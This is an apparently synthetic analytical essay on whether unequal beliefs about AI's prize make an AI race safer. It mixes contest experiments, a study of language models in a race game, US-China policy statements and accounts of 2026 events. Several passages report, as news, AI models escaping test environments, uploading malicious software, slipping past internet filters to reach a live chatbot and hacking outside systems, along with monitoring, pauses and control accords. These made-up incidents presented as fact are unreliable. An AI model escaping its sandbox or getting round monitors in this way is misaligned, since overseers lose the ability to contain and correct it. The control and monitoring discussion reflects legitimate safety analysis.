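| | Disadvantaged | 42 | 61 |
| | Advantaged | 42 | 62 |

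Disadvantaged people spent less than evenly matched people in all three cases. With the prize of 1,000, they spent 27% less. Their advantaged opponents spent almost exactly as much as evenly matched people did, although they could have bought the same chance of winning for less. In Fonseca's experiment, however, both sides cut their spending by more than a quarter.

March and Sahm note that Fonseca's prize was worth only about 20p. They also cite an experiment by Bettina Rockenbach and Marcin Waligora in which only the disadvantaged side tried less when its effort cost twice as much as the other side's, but both sides tried less when it cost four times as much. An advantaged side may therefore ease off only when its advantage is large.

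March and Sahm suggest that favourites keep trying because they expect to win and would be more disappointed to lose. In their model, this has the same effect on a favourite as a larger prize. A company that has long been ahead in AI might feel the same way, and would then be slow to reduce its effort even if its rival lost interest.

### What happens to speed

Tickets determine who wins, so they are a better proxy for the speed a developer gains by cutting corners than points, which measure spending on effort. In March and Sahm's experiment, advantaged students spent as many points as evenly matched students did but got twice as many tickets.

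Neither paper compares an unequal contest with an equal one that has the same average prize, but we can use their results to do so. With the prize of 1,000, the unequal contest is equivalent to one with prizes of 2,000 and 1,000. We should therefore compare it with a contest between two people who each have a prize of 1,500, or who each get 1.5 tickets per point. Equals should spend the same number of points however many tickets a point buys, so we can multiply the equal group's spending by 1.5 to get their number of tickets. The table shows how inequality changes the number of tickets, treating everyone as if they had spent the average amount.

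| Change in tickets | March and Sahm, predicted | March and Sahm, observed | Fonseca, predicted | Fonseca, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged side | +19% | +33% | +18% | +2% |
| Both sides together | −11% | −9% | −16% | −28% |
| Winner's average | −1% | +10% | −3% | −16% |

Total effort fell in both experiments, by about as much as predicted in one and by more than predicted in the other. If corner-cutting by either side could cause a disaster, both results would suggest that disagreement makes the race safer. If only the winner's corner-cutting could cause one, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, March and Sahm's results suggest that disagreement makes the race more dangerous, while Fonseca's suggest the opposite.

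### Does the disadvantaged side give up?

In the last ten rounds of Fonseca's experiment, about a third of the disadvantaged side's bids were 20 points or less, and about a quarter were over 100, more than twice the equilibrium amount. An average can hide this difference between people who drop out and people who fight, so a leader facing such a rival would be unwise to plan for the average bid.

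Fonseca also tested whether an advantaged person who moves first can deter the other from bidding. In theory, the first mover should bid 86 points, about twice as much as when both sides choose at the same time, and the disadvantaged person should then bid nothing. First movers actually bid 64 on average. In roughly two fifths of the later rounds, they bid between 60 and 100 and the disadvantaged person bid little or nothing. In many others, the disadvantaged person responded with a very large bid.

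Even successful deterrence of this kind would do little to make an AI race safer. The first mover drives its rival out by committing to a large effort that it cannot take back. If effort stands for corner-cutting, the first mover has already cut corners by the time its rival leaves.

People may also stay in a highly decisive contest, where a small advantage in effort almost settles the result. Fonseca describes an earlier experiment of this kind by Weimann, Yang and Vogt, in which two equally able people moved in turn. The second mover should have stayed out once the first had committed enough effort. Instead, second movers often punished large efforts by matching them, which left first movers with nothing to gain on average.

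People may also react differently to a handicap than to a smaller prize. In *Inequality and Competitive Effort*, Fallucchi, Ramalingam and colleagues (2021) compared contests with unequal resources, unequal abilities and unequal possible outcomes. Effort was highest with unequal abilities, because the disadvantaged side reacted very aggressively. The researchers suggest that money matters less to people when the procedure is biased. A company that only expects less from AI doesn't face a biased procedure, so experiments with handicaps may exaggerate how hard it would compete.

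Few experiments vary the value of the prize. *Sequential Contests with Incomplete Information*, by Brookins, Matros and Tzachrista, did so in contests where people moved in turn. It compared equal prizes, unequal prizes that both people knew, and unequal prizes where each person knew only the value of their own. People's behaviour fit simple rules of thumb better than it fit the theory. Someone using a rule of thumb may not work out what a rival's lack of interest implies, and so may miss a chance to slow down.

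Contests between groups can turn out differently from contests between individuals. Fallucchi, Fatas and colleagues (2018) compared groups whose members were equally able with groups whose members differed in ability. Several theories predict less effort when the mixed groups compete, but the researchers found more. AI developers are large groups of people with different abilities, so results from contests between individuals may not apply to them.

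### Spending more than equilibrium predicts

People often spend more in these contests than the equilibrium predicts. In Fonseca's experiment, players in the equal contest spent 139% more than predicted in the first ten rounds and 71% more in the last ten. Both sides of the unequal contest also spent more than twice the predicted amount in the first ten rounds. Practice reduced the excess, but AI companies will not race 30 times for the same prize, so the early rounds may be the better guide.

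Higher stakes may reduce overspending. With a prize of €10, equal players in March and Sahm's experiment spent only 4% more than predicted. When the players were unequal, however, the advantaged side spent 17% more than predicted and the disadvantaged side spent 14% less.

One explanation for overspending is that people enjoy winning for its own sake. This weakens the reassuring argument because the enjoyment adds proportionally more to a small prize than to a large one. In the earlier example, the laggard values the prize at 0.43 and has a stake of 0.3, so a leader with a gap of 0.3 can be completely safe. If beating the leader is worth another 0.2 to the laggard, its stake rises to 0.39. The leader's safety then falls to 0.78, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 22%.

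Some people may also overspend because they dislike earning less than their opponent. Fonseca finds that this could explain about 80% of the bids, but not the most extreme ones. A laggard with this motive would try to deny its rival the prize even if it valued the prize little.

The evidence still supports some reduction in total effort when one side cares less about the prize, but because people overspend, the reduction starts from a higher level than the models assume. In Fonseca's experiment, unequal contestants overspent by less than equal ones did. An experiment by Davis and Reilly, which Fonseca also describes, varied the prize directly. People bid above the equilibrium in both raffles and all-pay auctions, but introducing someone who valued the prize more reduced the excess.

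### An AI race for a prize of £2

None of these contests includes a choice between safety and speed. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, introduced earlier, does. Unsafe development moves a player's company forward one and a half steps instead of one, and it also earns more points in every round:

| Own choice | Opponent plays safe | Opponent plays unsafe |
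|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasts nine rounds on average. The prize is 100 points, worth £2, and tied players get 50 points each. A player who wins or ties can still lose everything. The chance of this is the maximum risk for the player's group (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player chose unsafe development. For example, a winner who chose unsafe development in a third of the rounds, with a maximum risk of 60%, has a 20% chance of losing everything.

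The rules imply the following expected earnings for a race of nine rounds.

| Player's choices | Opponent's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Unsafe except once | Always unsafe | 17 | 17 | 17 |

A single unsafe move against a careful opponent wins the whole prize, so it is worthwhile even when the maximum risk is 90%. If both players then race all the way, they may lose nearly everything. Under this design, as the last row shows, a player who deliberately finishes just behind gives up the prize but keeps the higher round earnings without any risk. Even someone with no interest in the prize has a reason to choose unsafe development, so the share of unsafe choices does not measure how much a player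 wants to win.

Participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. Domingos and Han compared these choices with an evolutionary model in which people copy successful strategies. At its main setting, the model predicts unsafe development about 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. Participants responded far less to the change in incentives than the model predicted, and a version with much more random behaviour fitted their choices better. Their choices in a separate gambling task did not predict how they played.

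The opponent's previous move was a better guide to what a player would do. This suggests that a careful side can be drawn into a race, but it doesn't show that a side sceptical about the prize would be, because both players always had the same prize.

### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared the human participants with seven language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each playing the game against copies of itself. In the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it 22% and 33% of the time.

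The models also responded differently to risk. Gemini 3 Flash always chose unsafe development when the maximum risk was 10%, and did so 54% of the time when it was 90%. Claude Opus 5 chose it almost always at 10% and almost never at 90%. GPT-5-nano chose it between 12% and 15% of the time at every risk level. People differed from one another far more than runs of most models did, so a model with the same average as people did not necessarily play like them.

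Instructing a model to play a risk-seeking executive instead of a very cautious one raised its share of unsafe choices by between 51 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how they played.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test to another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected earnings correctly only 17% of the time. A model that makes such errors may choose unsafe development without having correctly worked out what it could gain.

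Neither study varied the prize or gave the players unequal prizes. The prize was always 100 points, including in the races Pham and colleagues ran with three to five players. The results therefore cannot show whether a convinced player is more reckless or whether a sceptical opponent lets that player slow down.

### An experiment that would test the question

In the AI-race game, only the player who took the risks could lose everything, whereas in a shared disaster the careful side loses too. The game also gave every player a high stake in winning. If a single unsafe move decided a nine-round race and no setback followed, the winner earned about 110 points and the loser about 9, so losing was nearly as bad as the zero points left after a setback. That is a stake of about 0.9 on the scale used by Armstrong and colleagues.

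A direct test could give each member of a pair £10, which both would lose in a disaster. One would start with a capability lead of 0.2. Both would begin at complete safety and take turns either lowering their own safety level or leaving it unchanged, until neither wanted to go lower. The person with the higher score would win, and the winner's safety level would set the chance of a disaster, in which case nobody would receive the prize. Unsafe choices would earn no extra reward, so a person who lost interest in the prize would have no reason to keep making them.

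A prize of £40 gives a stake of 0.8, £10 gives 0.5 and £2.50 gives 0.2. The model of Armstrong and colleagues, extended to unequal stakes, then predicts:

| Leader's prize | Laggard's prize | Predicted chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| £10 | £10 | 60% |
| £40 | £2.50 | 0% |
| £2.50 | £40 | 75% |
| £40 | £40 | 75% |
| £2.50 | £2.50 | 0% |

The first three rows have the same average stake, so comparing them would isolate the effect of disagreement. The experimenter would record when the laggard stopped lowering its safety and whether the leader then stopped too, which would answer the two questions separately. A second version could let luck partly determine the winner, because in the models a convinced leader is less careful when luck plays a part.

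An experiment that assigned people different prizes would still leave out conflicting beliefs. People who know that their prizes differ have nothing to disagree about, whereas a convinced company and a sceptical one make different forecasts about the same technology. The experimenter could instead make the prize depend on a future event, such as whether a certain share price will rise within a month, and pay whoever wins £40 if it does and £2.50 if it does not. People who disagreed strongly about the event would race each other, and in half the pairs each person would see the other's forecast before starting. The experimenter would have to ask for everyone's forecast again afterwards, because someone who learns that an opponent expects a small prize might start to expect one too.

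## What is known about the United States, China and the leading AI companies

American leaders describe AI as a contest that one country will win, while Chinese documents focus on using AI throughout the economy. If those statements reflect what each country believes, unequal beliefs could make the race safer, because the United States is ahead and could be careful with less risk of being overtaken by a sceptical China. But the evidence for Chinese scepticism is mixed, and the leading American companies are also racing one another.

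### What American leaders say they could win

The White House's *Winning the Race* (2025), the national AI strategy, opens with President Trump's statement that the country must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), collects similar statements. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a government programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Trump has since declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

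Statements like these are about losing as well as winning. Dominance is valuable partly because the rival doesn't have it. Someone who believes the winner will dominate therefore has more at stake in winning, both because they expect a large prize and because they expect to suffer if the other side wins.

American companies expect a large prize too, but they also warn of disaster. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Anthropic, in a leaked share prospectus, laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was meanwhile seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A company that expects both a larger prize and a greater risk of disaster does not necessarily have a greater stake in winning.

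Trump seems to agree with the companies about the prize but not about the danger. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that Trump thinks fears about AI are overblown. A government that considers a disaster unlikely will take the same risks as one that wants the prize more, so we can't infer from his refusal to slow down how much he thinks winning is worth.

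### What China appears to want

Much Chinese writing treats AI as a way to make the existing economy more productive. In November 2026 the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), an article on building a fair system of global AI governance. It calls for realising AI's value to the "real economy", leaving industry room to experiment, and setting red lines for safety. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (Zhou, 2026), an essay on AI and international order, describes AI as first of all an advanced tool, citing uses such as quality checks in factories and automated customer service.

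Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Parekh (2026) finds in *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China* that the heads of American AI companies have written a series of essays about where AI is going and what could go wrong, while their Chinese counterparts have not.

The behaviour of Chinese companies also gives some support to this view. According to Zhou, three of the strongest Chinese models of 2026 are Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, and their makers publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who accepts the licence can then run the model without paying its developer. A company that expected its model to bring lasting dominance would have a strong reason to keep the weights secret. But giving a model away is also a good way for a trailing company to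 attract users. Meta, an American company, gave away a version of its strongest model in August 2026.

Some evidence also suggests that Chinese companies want much the same prize as American ones. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The chief AI scientist of Tencent, another Chinese company, calls it "a very plain idea" that AI could build better AI. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now expect AGI but not superintelligence.

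Even if that impression is right, companies in the two countries may have nearly the same stake in winning, because making an already large prize larger barely raises the stake. A Chinese company that expects AI to do most human work already expects an enormous prize, and also expecting superintelligence would not make it much keener to race.

Official Chinese writing on AI is also about more than factories. Qing Yuan's (2026) *Qiushi* essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, opens by calling AI a strategic technology that is reshaping the international balance of power. Even so, the US and Chinese governments probably hold unequal beliefs about the prize, but the evidence that their leading companies do is much weaker.

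### A Chinese warning about disaster

Qing Yuan's essay on the difficulties of governing AI worldwide attracted attention for one sentence, in which Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", and that the result could threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and the essay does not call for slowing down.

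The warning is about disaster, so it is little evidence of how large a prize China expects. But a greater fear of disaster lowers the stake in winning, just as a smaller prize does. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, if that fear lowered China's stake from 0.8 to 0.5, an American team leading by 0.2 could keep a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.25.

Before the essay appeared, Chinese policymakers were already working on some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers warn about, according to the Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In September 2026 China published the third version of its AI safety governance framework. Nicolas Miailhe, who runs an organisation that promotes international cooperation on AI safety, says the framework covers both loss of control and malicious use (Zhang 2026, *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, an interview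 about what to do if AI has a 20% chance of destroying humanity).

Fear of disaster can also give a side a reason to race if it thinks its rival is the careless one. In July 2026 the *Qiushi* website published Zhong Yan (2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Who should take the blame if AI escapes control?). The article argues that the United States pays too little attention to safety and that AI is very likely to go badly wrong as a result. It also firmly rejects giving up AI development. A country that believes this has what Tan calls a saviour premium, an extra reason to finish first because it expects its own system to be safer. The Chinese warnings are therefore consistent with both the reassuring case and the alarming one.

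### Why these statements are weak evidence

People who talk about the AI race usually want something from their audience. American officials and companies that want public money or lighter regulation benefit from describing a close race for a huge prize. A company selling shares has a commercial reason to describe a large prize and a legal reason to list every serious danger. China would benefit if American leaders thought it was not racing. Qing Yuan also criticises countries that impose export controls on AI, and China has a better chance of getting those controls relaxed if it looks cooperative.

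Such statements can change the race even when they are insincere. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. By announcing a strategy of seeking dominance, the United States may persuade Chinese leaders that they face a convinced rival, and so draw a sceptical China into the race. Rendall and colleagues warn the United States against provoking a race in this way.

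Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence, though they are often ambiguous too. Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that the company gives safety some weight. But as Basu reports, OpenAI was raising a very large sum privately at the same time, so the delay may have cost it little.

### Who is ahead, and by how much

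The best public American models are very close in capability. Zvi (2026), in the weekly AI news review *AI #195*, compares Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both from November 2026. They score the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, and Astra is three points behind on the index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

Chinese models are not far behind the leading American ones. Zhou reports that in July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 came fourth among the 189 models that Artificial Analysis had tested. It beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and came first in a test of writing code for websites. Zhou concludes that the gap between the two countries is narrowing, while Trump said in September that the United States was "leading China by a lot". Both have a reason to favour the view they hold, and American companies have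 released several stronger models since the ranking Zhou cites. An American lead of some months is more plausible than a tie or a lead of years.

Public rankings leave out unreleased models, so a company that delays a release for safety reasons looks closer to its rivals than it is. Zhong Yan notes that the models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 included one more capable than anything OpenAI had put on sale. The lead may also be short-lived. In a cybersecurity plan published in April 2026, OpenAI predicted that advanced hacking ability would not stay with a few American companies for long.

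The small gap between the American companies undermines the reassuring argument. In the extended model of Armstrong and colleagues, the rival with the smallest gap relative to its stake limits the leader's safety. Suppose a Chinese developer is 0.2 behind with a stake of 0.2, and a second American company is 0.02 behind with a stake of 0.8. (These numbers are only illustrative, since no test measures capability on the model's scale.)

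The Chinese developer would not overtake even if the leader chose complete safety, but the American one would if the leader's safety rose above 0.02/0.8 = 0.025. Raising the Chinese developer's stake to 0.8 would make no difference, because its limit would be 0.25, still above the American developer's 0.025. Luck would make these limits less sharp, as it does in the other models. But as long as two keen American companies are almost level, China's lack of interest does little to help either of them slow down.

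### Whether the leaders are more careful

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, more capable teams take more precautions when each team knows only its own capability. American companies publish more detailed safety rules than one would expect from teams that had stopped caring about safety. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "critical" level of dangerous capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. Under the framework, OpenAI's leaders make the final decision and can reject the recommendations of the company's internal safety group.

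Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three in which its models had escaped the test environment, according to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article on OpenAI's second pause. The models gained access to real computer systems and uploaded a malicious software package. Two of the affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

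This is difficult to compare with conduct in China because the American evidence comes largely from companies' own disclosures, while the main Chinese document is a government framework. A company that reports more accidents may have had more of them, or may have looked harder for them.

Developers clearly differ in whether they publish their models' weights, but the effect of publishing on safety is disputed. A developer cannot monitor or recall a model once other people have copies. According to The Straits Times, though, Chinese developers argue that open weights let cybersecurity teams inspect a model and adapt it for defence.

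There is also evidence that the leaders cut corners. In a 2025 paper in the RAND collection, Miles Brundage argues that competition was already leading AI companies to neglect safety and security. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The alarming case predicts such corner-cutting by closely matched companies. The published safety rules fit the prediction that leaders are more careful, but American companies may also publish them because lawmakers, customers and investors ask for them.

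### Why OpenAI paused

OpenAI slowed down twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. It first stopped some work in July, after its models broke into Hugging Face. In August it suspected that its next model, Astra, had reached the critical level for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's own framework then required it to slow development. OpenAI said the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It did not mention competitors in its explanation.

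The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. OpenAI was training an AI agent to search a stored copy of the web. The agent found a gap in the filters meant to keep it off the live internet and used the gap to contact a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to Beijing Business Today.

OpenAI's safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the incident had exposed a gap in its controls. OpenAI stopped the affected training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI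 resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

During the pause OpenAI also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI was concerned about unauthorised behaviour. On the same day the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning before continuing it.

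Nothing in this record suggests that OpenAI slowed because a rival had fallen behind or lost interest, and its rivals were close when it stopped. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, kept going after its rival had dropped out. OpenAI's pauses therefore do not support the argument that a sceptical rival lets the leader slow down. They do show that a company in a close race will sometimes stop when its own systems frighten it, which the model of Armstrong and colleagues does not predict for evenly matched rivals.

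A lab that pauses briefly may still be racing. In Gan's example with three competing labs, a lab would accept an 11-day delay if it improved the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 3%, for instance from 50% to 51.5%. Repairing a known hole in a security system could easily improve the chance by that much. A pause of several months would be much stronger evidence that the pressure to race had eased.

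Before the September incident, Altman had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with competing companies, although agreement looked difficult, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Anthropic took similar steps after its own incidents, moving about 150 engineers from products to safety and reliability and pausing nonessential training. This looks like a stag hunt, in which each company is willing to be careful if the others are. But both companies had just had accidents and were under pressure from lawmakers, so they might have slowed down whatever their rivals did. OpenAI was also short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 service.

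### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, while OpenAI's training was still on hold, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" in the title is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

The accord asks each company for four layers of control, which Gan sets out:

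1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the results.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that a committee of about ten people would oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord leaves open the possibility that the steps will later become law. Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

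The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. It does not limit how fast a company may develop AI or require anyone to publish audit results. An earlier federal measure was also voluntary. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes a June 2026 order that invited companies to submit their most advanced models for review before release.

Safety controls could reduce the danger even without a limit on speed. In Gan's example, raising the share of computing power that every lab spends on safety from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4%.

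The accord might do more if the companies' meetings produced a minimum standard that auditors could enforce. We can test this by extending the model of Armstrong and colleagues again. As before, the leader and a second American company are 0.02 apart, each with a stake of 0.8, and a Chinese developer is 0.2 behind the leader. A minimum safety level of 0.6 would stop the second company from cutting safety further to overtake the leader, which could then win with a safety level of 0.62.

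| Minimum safety level | Chance of disaster if the Chinese stake is 0.2 | Chance of disaster if the Chinese stake is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| 0.6 for the American companies | 38% | 38% if the Chinese developer stays behind, but it overtakes: 60% |
| 0.6 for all three | 38% | 38% |

Without a minimum safety level, the Chinese developer's beliefs about the prize have no effect, because the American companies drive each other's precautions down. If a minimum binds only the American companies, those beliefs matter. The Chinese developer stays behind if it is sceptical about the prize, but if it is convinced, it overtakes with a safety level just under 0.4, because the American companies are not allowed to cut their precautions any further.

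A minimum that also bound the Chinese developer would remove this danger, but it would need an agreement between the two governments. In September 2026 Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to share information about the dangers of AI. After they met again in November, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". According to jacquesthibs, China's record of that meeting is short and adds little detail. Miailhe thinks the two countries should begin by monitoring and responding to safety incidents together. He also expects that other countries will have little reason to slow down on their own if either of the two refuses to be bound.
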